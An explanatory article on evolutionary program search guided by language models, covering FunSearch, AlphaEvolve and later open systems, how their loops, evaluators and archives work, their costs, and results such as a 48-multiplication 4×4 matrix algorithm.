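# Evolutionary search with language models for discovering algorithms and code, and what it adds to AI capability

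## What is evolutionary search guided by a language model?

Evolutionary search guided by a language model is a method for finding computer programs that do well on a measurable task. A language model rewrites existing programs, separate software runs and scores each new version, and the higher-scoring versions become the starting points for more rewriting. Mathematicians have used the method to construct objects that beat earlier records, and engineers have used it to speed up code already running in data centres. The two best-known systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), come from Google DeepMind.

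The vocabulary of evolutionary search comes from biology. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to many mathematical problems, describes a population of programs, a generator that mutates them and an evaluator that acts as the "fitness function". In plain terms, such a search has four parts: candidates, a way of making changed copies of them, a score for each copy, and a selection rule that favours the better copies as material for the next round.

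One example is online bin packing, where items of various sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin of fixed size immediately. The aim is to use few bins. A candidate program is a short function that takes the incoming item and the space left in each bin, and gives every bin a priority. The item goes into the bin with the highest priority. The evaluator is the code that runs this function on sample packing problems, checks that the output is valid, and returns a score based on the number of bins used. Programs that pass go into the archive, the store from which the search later draws a parent program for the model to change. It draws mostly high scorers, but sometimes a weaker program, which may contain an idea that the current best lacks. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) ran this search in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*,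 the paper that introduced FunSearch. They started from the common rule that puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

### Why a language model makes the edits

The scheme so far can work without a language model. For decades, researchers ran the same loop with random edits, an approach called genetic programming. Their software deleted, copied or swapped statements and kept the versions that scored better.

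Code is hard to improve through random edits because it is brittle. A slight change to a neural network's numbers usually changes its behaviour slightly, but changing one symbol in a program can stop it from running or make it compute something unrelated. Many useful changes also have several parts that only work together. Suppose a program needs five separate corrections, and a random edit has a one in twenty chance of making each one. The chance of making all five in one step is then one in 3.2 million, and if a program with four of the corrections scores no better than one with none, selection cannot accumulate them one at a time.

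In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared random edits with edits made by a language model. They took a program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. Random edits became exponentially less likely to repair the program as the number of bugs grew, and with all five in place, none of 100,000 attempts succeeded. A small language model did repair all five in a single step. It had been trained on recorded changes from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, so it had seen many human corrections. Misnamed variables are about the easiest bugs for such a model to fix, and repairing a known function is far from inventing a new one. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can make several matching changes at once, which random edits can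 hardly do at all.

Results on ordinary software are less lopsided. Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, sampled 1,000 edits of each of several types for JCodec, a Java video library, and counted how many passed the library's tests. Excluding edits that changed nothing, 91 of 967 random rearrangements of statements passed, as did 166 of 860 random insertions and 292 of 645 edits from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with the most successful prompt. With the barest prompt, none of the model's edits passed, often because its replies did not parse as Java.

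The model also produced many duplicate edits. Counting each distinct edit once, 154 of the model's edits passed, compared with 161 of the random insertions, so most of its advantage in the raw numbers came from duplicates. When the same team searched for faster versions of the code, the model's edits produced more improvements, but the largest improvement came from a random rearrangement (508 milliseconds, compared with 395 for the model's best). GPT-3.5 Turbo is now a very old model, and its pass rates are out of date. The lack of variety is a more general worry, because a search that keeps receiving the same suggestion isn't testing anything new.

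Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard the language model in FunSearch as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". This is a narrower role than talk of machine creativity might suggest. The search can work even if most of the model's programs are wrong, provided the evaluator rejects the failures.

### Which problems it suits

Evolutionary search guided by a language model can work only on problems where the answer can be written as a program, a machine can score that program, and the score reflects partial improvement.

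The first condition is looser than it sounds, because the program can build the desired object or search for it instead of being the object itself. In the FunSearch work, a program a few lines long generates a collection of more than 200,000 vectors. Searching over short programs is much easier than searching over lists of that size, at least when the object has some regularity that a program can use.

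The second condition rules out more tasks than the first. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) name it in *AlphaEvolve* as their system's main limitation, because it excludes tasks that depend on experiments done by hand. This rules out much of the natural sciences, except where a simulation can replace the laboratory experiment. Scoring speed also matters, because a search may have to score thousands or even millions of candidates.

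Bin packing meets all three conditions. The packing rule is a program, a computer can count the bins, and a rule that saves one bin in a hundred scores noticeably better than one that saves none. Proving a theorem fails the third condition. A proof can be written as code and checked by a machine, but the check returns only yes or no, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues see no clear way to score an unfinished proof by how close it is to complete. This is a difficulty for this kind of search, and other methods do use language models to find proofs. Sometimes a problem with a yes-or-no answer can be changed into one with a graded score. For example, instead of asking whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of logical conditions, one can ask how many clauses an assignment satisfies, a problem known as MAX-SAT. That number can improve gradually.

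The method can be a poor choice even for a problem that meets the conditions. Google Cloud's documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, advises against using the product for linear programming and similar problems, where existing algorithms find exact solutions and will probably do better. It also advises against starting from a description in plain English, because the search needs a working program to improve.

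### Some terms from machine learning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It writes by predicting one token after another. Processing more tokens takes more computation, so token counts are a convenient way to compare how much computation two searches use.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its predictions. The model learns them in training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed throughout a search, as they did in FunSearch. Such a search stores its gains in the archive and in the prompts drawn from it, so the model itself is no more capable afterward.

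Independent sampling is the simplest alternative to evolution. The model writes many programs from the task description alone, and the highest-scoring one is kept. No attempt builds on an earlier one, so the method needs no archive or parents. It can still work surprisingly well with enough attempts, so any claim that evolution helps has to be tested against it.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, assigning each attempt a reward, and adjusting the model's weights so that outputs like the highly rewarded ones become more likely. In the version relevant here, a program assigns the reward, for instance by running tests on the model's code or comparing its answer with a known one. Many of the tasks that can be scored this way are also suitable for evolutionary search. Reinforcement learning changes the model, which may then do better on other problems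 too, whereas evolutionary search with a frozen model improves only the program.

### From genetic programming to a cloud product

Genetic programming developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, most visibly in the work of computer scientist John Koza. It had successes in scheduling and in fitting formulas to data. But researchers had to choose by hand the functions, variables and kinds of edit the search could use, and a set that suited one domain seldom suited another.

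In 2022, Lehman and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, replaced the hand-written edits with a code model. Besides the bug-fixing test, they used it to design walking robots in a two-dimensional simulation, where a Python program generated each robot. Starting from one mediocre design written by a person, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs in a domain absent from the model's training data. They then used those programs to train a new model that could produce a robot to suit a given terrain. In *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (2024), Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly formally described the general method, in which prompts to a model replace each of the traditional operations.

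FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, moved the method from toy domains to open problems. Its best-known result is a cap set, a collection of points in a certain finite space with no three in a line, that is larger than any previously known in eight dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that such a record is useful evidence because a construction better than every published one is unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

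Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of model outputs to evolve a single Python function of ten or twenty lines. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files in any programming language and needs only thousands of outputs. Google published results and a description but not the code, and others soon wrote their own versions. *OpenEvolve* (2025), a Hugging Face community article, introduced an open-source implementation six days after the announcement. In September, *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presented another, from Sakana AI, with the stated aim of needing fewer samples.

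Google meanwhile turned AlphaEvolve into a product. It announced a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made the system available to all of them on July 9, 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The customer provides a seed program, marks the parts that may be changed, and supplies an evaluator. Google's service sends back altered programs, which the customer runs and scores on machines it chooses. The customer therefore makes the hardest judgement, which is deciding what counts as better.

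### Three ways it could make AI more capable

People who say that evolutionary search advances AI can mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

People who say that evolutionary search adds to AI capability may mean that it gets better answers out of an unchanged model. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a way to spend more computation when a model is in use, and they say it improves results well beyond what repeated sampling achieves. Establishing that requires a comparison in which repeated sampling has the same model, evaluator and budget. A new mathematical record shows that the whole system can reach the answer, but independent sampling might have reached it too, perhaps for less money.

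Or they may mean that the search finds better components for building and running models, such as faster low-level code, better chip circuits and improved training procedures. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that Google now regularly uses it to design its next generation of AI chips. For this kind of gain, the saving in the finished system matters, and the comparison with sampling hardly does. Making a routine much faster may save little, because the routine may account for only a small part of the total cost of training, and cheaper training leads to a better model only if someone spends the savings on building one. The programs a search produces can also serve as training data, as the robots did in 2022, and Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on AlphaEvolve's results. In 2025 they called the gains to their own infrastructure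 and models moderate, and said that improvements took months to feed into the next version of the system.

Evolutionary search can also be used to look for better agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and the code, prompts and tools around the model are called its scaffold. Since a scaffold is a program and can be scored on a set of test tasks, evolutionary search can rewrite it just as it would rewrite a packing rule. The resulting agent may do more with the same weights, or it may only have adapted to the test tasks. To find out, researchers have to test it on tasks that weren't used in the search, and preferably with other models too. If the agent's job is to write and improve code, it may also have become better at improving agents, but a higher score on ordinary programming tasks isn't enough to show this.

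## How does a search run, from first program to best program?

Most of the newer systems keep AlphaEvolve's loop and change one or two parts, so this section explains that loop, using a small problem as an example. The problem is to place two circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Researchers use the same puzzle with 26 circles as a standard test, but two circles are few enough to check by hand.

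In outline, a search works like this:

```
archive = seed program and its score
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = programs drawn from the archive
    prompt = task + examples + parent, with their scores
    edit   = the model's reply to the prompt
    child  = parent with the edit applied
    result = evaluator's verdict on child, cheap tests first
    if child is valid: add child and result to archive
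return the highest-scoring program in the archive
```

### The seed program and the evaluator

For the two circles, the seed program is a function that returns a centre and a radius for each circle. It puts them side by side, at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5), each with a radius of 0.25. The evaluator runs the function and checks that each centre lies at least one radius from every side of the square, so that the circles fit inside it, and that the centres are at least as far apart as the sum of the radii, so that the circles don't overlap. The seed passes both checks, with the circles just touching, and scores 0.5.

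In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator is usually a Python function named "evaluate" that returns one or more numbers, and higher is always better. The user puts a comment line before and after each block of code that the model may change, and the rest of the code stays fixed. According to Novikov and colleagues, the seed program has to be complete but can be very crude, such as one-line functions that return a constant.

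The user has to decide how much of the program the model will write. In FunSearch's mathematical problems, the fixed code, or skeleton, already contained a greedy procedure that added vectors to a collection one at a time, and the model wrote only the function that ranked the vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also ran the search without this skeleton, so the model had to write code that produced the whole ordered list, and the results were much worse. A skeleton saves the model from rewriting what people already know how to write, but the search can't find a program that doesn't fit the skeleton.

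Most systems start from a single seed program. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a system that first has a model write several seeds, telling it to make each one different from the earlier ones, and keeps even those that score poorly. Removing this step lowered the average final score from 68.3 to 62.8 on a benchmark about ordering database transactions. On a benchmark about running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back, the average fell from 50.2 to 42.3, close to the score of the program before any search. Each average covers only three runs, but the second drop is large compared with the spread between runs.

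### Choosing a parent

The search begins each pass through the loop by drawing a program from the archive. Lange and colleagues found that always drawing the best program gave quick early gains on the 26-circle problem, but then the search stopped improving. This can happen when every small change to the best program makes it worse.

The ShinkaEvolve system gives each program a weight, which it calculates by multiplying two numbers. The first rises with the program's score, measured against the median. The second is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of children the program already has. A program with no children keeps its full weight and one with nine children keeps a tenth of it, so the system gradually picks even a very good program less often as a parent.

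OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, by default spends a fixed 30 percent of its steps on exploration (trying something different) and 70 percent on exploitation (refining what already scores well). Cemri, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdaEvolve* that no fixed split suits a whole search. They report that OpenEvolve gets stuck on the 26-circle problem unless someone stops it after 100 rounds and restarts it with settings meant for refinement.

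AdaEvolve adjusts the split as it goes. When a child beats the best program in its population, the system records the relative gain, for instance 0.1 for a gain of 10 percent. A child that fails to beat it counts as zero. The system keeps a running average *G* of the squared gains, in which recent ones weigh most, and explores with probability

0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √*G*),

leaving out a small constant under the root. With no recent gains, *G* is near zero and the probability is about 70 percent. Large gains push it down towards 10 percent, on the reasoning that a productive line deserves more refinement.

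The formula usually changes the probability of exploring only slightly. If every child improved the best score by 10 percent, *G* would settle at 0.01, and the probability would fall only to about 65 percent. Gains late in a search are usually far smaller, so by this formula AdaEvolve explores close to 70 percent of the time for most of a run. When Cemri and colleagues replaced the adjustable rate with OpenEvolve's fixed 30 percent, the average score over three runs on the 26-circle problem fell from 2.629 to 2.591. This may show only that 30 percent is too low for that problem. A comparison with a fixed 70 percent would have been a better test of whether adapting the rate helps.

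### Building the prompt

A FunSearch prompt contains little more than two programs from the archive, the weaker labelled version 0 and the stronger version 1, followed by the heading of an empty version 2 for the model to fill in. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs worked better than one, and that adding more helped little.

AlphaEvolve's prompts are much longer. They contain the parent, several other programs with their scores and outputs, and instructions for the edit. The user can add equations, code or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also vary the wording at random and have the model write additional instructions, which evolve in a separate archive.

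Whole programs use many tokens, and two programs that look different may rest on the same idea. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model state its strategy in plain language before it writes each program, and stores the statement with the code in the archive. The search groups programs by strategy. Its prompts then include one example from the parent program's group and one from another group, showing only their strategy statements and scores. Leaving out the code cuts that part of the prompt to between a tenth and a hundredth of its former length. Every ten rounds, a model reads all the statements and lists which strategies still bring gains, which have stopped doing so, and which the search has hardly tried.

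SeaEvo is an addition to OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve, so it is easy to compare each system with and without it. It raised scores by an average of 20.6 percent on four problems from computer systems research. On one of them, Prism, which involves assigning language models to shared processors, the best single run scored three times higher. That run probably raises the average a good deal. It also needs a closer look, because the six systems in Tanveer's comparison all scored about 26 on Prism, within 0.14 points of each other. The gain could be a real discovery, or the program could be exploiting a fault in the evaluator.

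Strategies written in plain language may also suit some models better than others. In a blog post on LEVI, Tanveer reports that a code outline of simulated annealing (a standard method of random search) worked better for a small model than a suggestion to try it, which left too much room for interpretation.

### The edit

The model replies with pairs of code fragments. The first fragment in each pair copies a passage of the parent program exactly, and the second is its replacement. AlphaEvolve finds the passage and replaces it, so the model can change three lines of a long file without writing out the rest. If the program is short, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead. ShinkaEvolve uses both kinds of edit, and sometimes gives the model a second program from the archive with instructions to combine the two programs.

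Suppose the model moves the circles in the two-circle problem to opposite corners, because the diagonal of a square is longer than its side. The centres are at (*r*, *r*) and (1 − *r*, 1 − *r*), and this first child sets the radius *r* to 0.3. The distance between the centres is √2 × 0.4, or about 0.566, but the radii add up to 0.6, so the circles overlap. The evaluator rejects the program, even though placing the circles on the diagonal is a better idea than the seed's. FunSearch discards such programs, so a later reply would have to come up with the diagonal again. LEVI passes error messages on to the next attempt, at least while it is writing its seeds.

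Another child also uses the diagonal, but calculates the largest radius that fits. The circles touch when √2 × (1 − 2*r*) = 2*r*, which gives *r* = 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.2929, and a score of about 0.586. (A program that used the rounded value 0.2929 would fail a strict check, because the circles would overlap by about 0.00003.) The child goes into the archive as the new best program.

No later child can beat it. Call the sum of the two radii *s*. The centres can be at most 1 − *s* apart horizontally, and the same vertically, so the distance between them is at most √2 × (1 − *s*). That distance must also be at least *s*, so *s* can't exceed 2 − √2, or about 0.586. But the evaluator returns only scores, and a score doesn't show whether it is the highest possible, so the search would continue until its budget ran out.

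*Evolution Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 157,000 edits that a large open model made inside OpenEvolve, on 371 tasks. 39.4 percent of the edits scored higher than the parent program, 19.2 percent scored the same and 41.3 percent scored lower. The team had removed edits that ended in errors, so the share of all replies that improved on the parent would be lower. Beating the parent is also much easier than beating the best program in the archive.

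### Which model writes it

AlphaEvolve originally used two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, made most of the suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally made better ones.

ShinkaEvolve uses language models from several companies and adjusts how often it calls each one during the search. It does this with a bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing tries between options whose value is unknown. Models whose edits have improved programs more get more calls, but the others still get some. The algorithm credits a model for how far its edit outscores the parent program (or the seed program, if that scored higher), and the formula favours one large gain over several small ones. Lange and colleagues compared this with choosing models at random with equal probability. They call the improvement significant in one place and slight in another, so the comparison is weak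 evidence that the method helps.

LEVI assigns different types of edit to different models. About 90 percent of calls go to small models, which make one limited change to one parent. At intervals, or when progress stops, a larger model receives strong programs from clearly different parts of the archive and must write one of a different kind from all of them. Small models produce broken code more often, but their calls are cheap enough to retry. On seven problems from systems research, Tanveer compared LEVI with the best published results of five other systems. LEVI had the highest score on six of them, and on most problems it spent $4.50, compared with $15 to $30 for the others.

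Including the large model doesn't always improve the result. Tanveer tested this by removing it from runs with a budget of 50 cents. On the transaction problem, the small model alone did slightly better than the mixture (67.4, compared with 64.7), because the winning programs were all refinements of one basic approach. On a problem about spreading the parts of a large AI model evenly across processors, the small model alone stalled at 57.2, while the mixture reached 63.9. Nobody can be sure in advance which kind of problem they have, so there is reason to keep some calls to a larger model.

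### Scoring without wasting computation

The evaluator runs code that no person has read, so it needs protection. FunSearch ran each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection. For the cap set problem, it stopped any program that ran for more than 30 seconds or used more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

AlphaEvolve can use much more computing time on each candidate, on the order of 100 hours, spread over many machines. To avoid using this much on unpromising programs, the user can arrange tests in stages of increasing difficulty. A candidate moves to the next stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones. For the circles, the first stage might check the arrangement with two circles and the second with 26. The risk is rejecting a program that does poorly on the small test but would have done well on the large one.

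Users can also have programs scored on several measures. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, so including them in the prompt leads the model to give more varied replies.

ShinkaEvolve saves evaluations by rejecting near-copies before it runs them. A separate model converts each new program into a list of numbers, with similar programs getting similar lists, and the system compares this list with those of programs already in the population. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. In Lange and colleagues' tests, comparing the lists helped substantially, and the language model's judgment added little.

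When scoring a candidate takes many calls to a language model, as in the search for a better prompt, LEVI tests candidates on a sample of the questions. Selection depends only on which candidate is better, so the scores can be inaccurate as long as they rank the candidates in nearly the right order. On four benchmarks, LEVI did about as well as GEPA, a system designed for evolving prompts, averaging 62.0 to GEPA's 61.3 with fewer than half as many attempts at questions. It scored higher on two of the benchmarks and lower on the other two.

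### How the archive keeps its variety

If the archive kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill with slight variations on a single program. Every prompt would then contain the same idea, and the model would mostly return it. Most current systems use at least one of two methods to prevent this, both older than language models.

The simpler method is to keep separate populations, called islands. FunSearch had ten, each starting with a copy of the seed. Each prompt drew programs from only one island, and the resulting programs went back to that island, so an idea that took over one island couldn't crowd out ideas on the others. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the five islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each with the top program from a randomly chosen remaining island. To choose programs for a prompt within an island, it grouped those with identical scores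 on every test input, favoured higher-scoring groups, and favoured shorter programs within a group.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested whether islands mattered on a task of building a large set of vectors whose full size is known. FunSearch found the full set in two of five runs, and a version with a single island found it in none of its five. That difference could easily be luck. The sets were also larger on average with several islands, which is somewhat better evidence.

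Later systems let islands exchange programs. In ShinkaEvolve, programs occasionally move between islands, but each island's best program stays where it is, so that the islands don't all become alike. AdaEvolve also decides which island gets the next call, and it compares their progress by dividing each gain by the best score on any island. Dividing by each island's own previous best would favor islands with low scores. If one island improved from 100 to 110 and another from 1 to 1.5, the second would look five times as productive, even though its programs still score far lower. When all the islands stall, AdaEvolve starts a new one.

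The other method, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind. The user defines the kinds by picking one or more features and dividing their ranges into cells. A new program enters the archive only if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the program already there. For the two circles, the feature could be the smaller radius divided by the larger. The seed has two equal circles, so its ratio is 1, and the diagonal program replaces it because it falls in the same cell and scores higher. Suppose a child then puts a circle of radius 0.5 in the middle of the square and one of radius 0.086 in a corner. It also scores about 0.586, but its ratio is 0.17, so it gets its own cell. A search that later moves on to 26 circles can draw on both layouts.

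An ordinary grid becomes unmanageable with many features. Ten features with five levels each make almost ten million cells, nearly all of which would stay empty. LEVI instead places a fixed number of reference points, 50 in the systems experiments, and assigns each program to the cell around the nearest one. The features can describe the code, such as its length and number of loops, or its behaviour, such as its score on each test. This also reduces the risk of using small models, which tend to repeat themselves, because a near-copy usually lands in an occupied cell and is discarded unless it scores higher than the program already there.

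Novikov and colleagues say only that islands and MAP-Elites both inspired AlphaEvolve's archive. OpenEvolve combines the two, describing programs by a few simple features such as code length. EvoX also evolves the search strategy itself.

### A stalled search

An AdaEvolve run on the 26-circle problem, using OpenAI's GPT-5, shows how these parts work together. The seed program scored 0.960. The first edit produced a dense layout that scored 2.439, and refinements raised the score to 2.541 by round 7. The next eight rounds brought no improvement.

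At round 15 AdaEvolve took its most drastic measure, which was to have a model read the problem, the evaluator and the recent failures and suggest a different approach. The suggestion was to replace the hand-written rules for adjusting the circles' layout with a standard numerical optimiser. The next edit did this and reached 2.610. After that the gains were tiny, and the run ended at 2.636, above AlphaEvolve's published 2.635.

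Cemri and colleagues removed parts of AdaEvolve one at a time, and this one mattered most. Without it, the average on the 26-circle problem fell from 2.629 to 2.521, a much bigger drop than from fixing the exploration rate. It is also the least evolutionary part, since it amounts to asking a capable model what is going wrong. Judging how worthwhile the other parts are requires comparisons with simpler searches.

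### What should evolve?

The user must also decide what form the evolving code takes. For the circles, it could be the answer itself, written as six numbers that give two centres and two radii. It could be a program that constructs the answer by a rule, such as "put the circles in opposite corners and enlarge them until they touch". Or it could be a program that searches for the answer, for example by starting from random positions and nudging the circles for several minutes.

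A constructor suits problems whose best answers have a regular structure. People can read its rule, and it may also generalise. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev and colleagues sometimes had AlphaEvolve write a single program to handle every size of a problem. They scored it across many sizes, hoping it would turn a pattern in the small cases into a general formula. They found this harder than solving a single size, but it led to some of their most interesting results.

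When an answer is irregular and no short rule describes it, a program that searches for the answer tends to work better than one that builds it from a rule. A search program also makes better use of the language model. A call to the model takes far longer than testing one arrangement of circles, but if the model writes a search program, a single call can start a search through millions of arrangements. AlphaEvolve runs each search program for a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds.

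Each search program can start from the best object found so far. This favours programs that make big changes early in a run and programs that make small improvements later. Several programs in succession often produce the final object, and the last one might do badly from a random start. This doesn't matter to a mathematician who only wants the object, but someone who wants a reusable algorithm should have every program start from scratch.

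In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets split the search program into three functions for the model to write: one produces a starting point, one improves it locally and one disturbs it. Fixed code then alternates between improving and disturbing. They reason that a model can write these three functions more easily than a complete optimiser.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch needs millions of samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that generating two million programs would take 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers two days, at a cost of $800 to $1,400. At that volume each program had to be cheap to generate and quick to test, so they chose a fast model over a better one. AlphaEvolve, whose programs can run to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, so it can use a stronger model and a slower evaluator.

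FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve's results improve steadily as its underlying model does. The prompts and edits probably explain the difference. FunSearch gave its model two short functions and almost no information about the problem, and had it write a third function, so extra knowledge or reasoning ability was of little use. AlphaEvolve gives its model background material and test results, and lets it change several parts of a program together. After 15 successive edits, one of its programs for finding faster ways to multiply matrices had a new optimiser, a new starting procedure and new terms in the quantity it minimised.

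FunSearch still needed a competent model. In the vector task, StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion weights, came close to the full set but never reached it in five runs. Random edits did clearly worse, and their results stopped improving even though the search went through more than 50 million programs.

### Cheap models and parallel workers

Georgiev and colleagues measured the effects of two of the choices AlphaEvolve users have to make: how strong a model to pay for and how many workers to run in parallel. They tested these on an autocorrelation inequality, a problem in mathematical analysis whose score is quick to compute.

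The expensive model cost about 15 times as much as the cheap one per input token and about 30 times as much per output token. In 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to get the same result. If the calls are equally long, the cheap model therefore costs between a seventh and a fifteenth as much. The cheapest way to beat the best published bound was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total.

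Making twice as many calls also means testing twice as many programs. If a cheap call costs a twentieth as much as an expensive one, the cheap model saves money only when testing a program costs less than about nine-tenths of an expensive call. Testing a mathematical construction that takes seconds to score costs well below that limit. If each test requires training a neural network for an hour, the expensive model costs less overall, and Tanveer gives the same warning about LEVI.

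Georgiev and colleagues report that the stronger model needs fewer calls, and that this gap tends to widen as problems get harder. On Nikodym sets, a harder problem about sets of points and lines, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so more calls did not make up for using a weaker model. Yet runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs with a few cheap calls mixed in. They suggest this may be because a weaker model produces worse ideas on average, but different ones, which would fit the other evidence that variety matters.

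One experiment compared searches with 2, 5, 10 and 20 workers, averaging over 100, 40, 20 and 10 runs respectively. With 20 workers, the search beat the published bound much sooner than with 2, but it used more calls in total. The workers share their best constructions, so the extra calls aren't simply duplicates. But improvements build on one another, and a worker that starts now can't use a result that another worker will find in a minute. When an improvement takes 15 successive edits, more workers can shorten the wait for each edit but can't make all 15 at once. Running fewer workers for longer therefore takes fewer calls, while running more makes sense when the user needs a result sooner.

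## What has the method discovered in mathematics and algorithms?

The most widely reported discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The best comparable earlier method, from 1969, needed 49.

### Matrix multiplication as a sum of tensors

The 2 × 2 case shows where such a saving comes from. Call the two matrices *A* and *B* and their product *C*. In the schoolbook method, each of the four entries of *C* is a sum of two products, such as *c*₁₂ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, so the whole calculation takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums and differences of entries. Two of the seven products are

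*p*₁ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and *p*₂ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂.

The sum of *p*₁ and *p*₂ is *c*₁₂, because the two *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ terms cancel. This entry still takes two multiplications, but *p*₁ is also used in *c*₂₂ and *p*₂ in *c*₁₁, and this reuse saves the eighth multiplication.

A tensor here is a three-dimensional table of numbers. The tensor for 2 × 2 multiplication has one axis for the entries of *A*, one for those of *B* and one for those of *C*. A cell contains 1 if the product of its entries of *A* and *B* is one of the terms added to form its entry of *C*, and 0 otherwise. Each multiplication in an algorithm like Strassen's also corresponds to a table, a simple one built from three lists of coefficients: how much of each entry of *A* to use, how much of each entry of *B*, and how much of the result to add to each entry of *C*. The number in each cell is the product of one coefficient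 from each list. The algorithm is correct if its simple tables add up, cell by cell, to the full tensor. Finding an algorithm with fewer multiplications therefore means writing the tensor as a sum of fewer simple tables.

For 4 × 4 matrices, the tensor has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, and writing it as a sum of 48 simple tables means choosing 2,304 coefficients that make every cell exactly right. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, nobody knows whether the best known sum, which has 23 terms, is the shortest.

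### From 49 multiplications to 48

Strassen's method takes 49 multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. It splits each matrix into four 2 × 2 blocks and multiplies the blocks as if they were numbers, which takes seven block multiplications. It then uses the same method for each block multiplication, which takes seven multiplications of individual entries.

Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve work on a program that searches for shorter sums. The seed was a standard numerical method that starts from random coefficients and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error between the resulting sum and the target. The evaluator ran each candidate program on several matrix sizes from many random starts. It scored the program on the fewest terms it reached and on the share of starts that reached that number. Because of the second measure, a program that reaches 49 terms more reliably than its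 parent counts as progress even if it hasn't set a record.

A numerical method of this kind tends to produce coefficients like 0.4998, so the sum is only approximately right. The evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number, so that a successful result was exact. One evolved change added a penalty for coefficients far from these values, which grew during the search. Others added random noise to the coefficients or occasionally replaced some of them at random, which helps a search that is stuck on a poor solution. The seed program already used complex numbers (numbers that include a multiple of √−1), and the algorithm eventually found uses them too.

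AlphaEvolve's evolved programs used fewer multiplications than the previous best methods for 14 matrix sizes. For example, they cut the number needed to multiply a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix from 66 to 63. For 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices, they only matched the previous best.

### What one multiplication is worth

The new algorithm also works on large matrices, because the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix can themselves be blocks. Each time the number of rows quadruples, the number of multiplications grows 48-fold, so an *n*-row matrix needs a number of multiplications that grows as *n* to the power log₄ 48, about 2.7925. With 49 multiplications per 4 × 4 product, the exponent is about 2.8074. For matrices with 4,096 rows, six rounds of splitting require 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12 percent fewer.

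Using complex numbers would cancel this gain for real matrices, since one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed the complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. A change of coordinates turns one multiplication algorithm into another with the same number of multiplications, and they found coordinates in which every coefficient is an ordinary fraction. They also note an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48 multiplications, although Novikov and colleagues believed it was.

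Additions also take time, and the 48-multiplication algorithm needs many of them. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced the total to about 7.375 *n*^2.7925 operations, compared with 6 *n*^2.8074 for the usual form of Strassen's method. By these formulas, the new algorithm needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows. Converting the matrices to a more convenient form first lowers the constants to 5.667 for the new algorithm and 5 for Strassen's, and the crossover to about 4,500 rows. These figures leave out smaller terms, including the operations used in the conversion, and count operations rather than running time.

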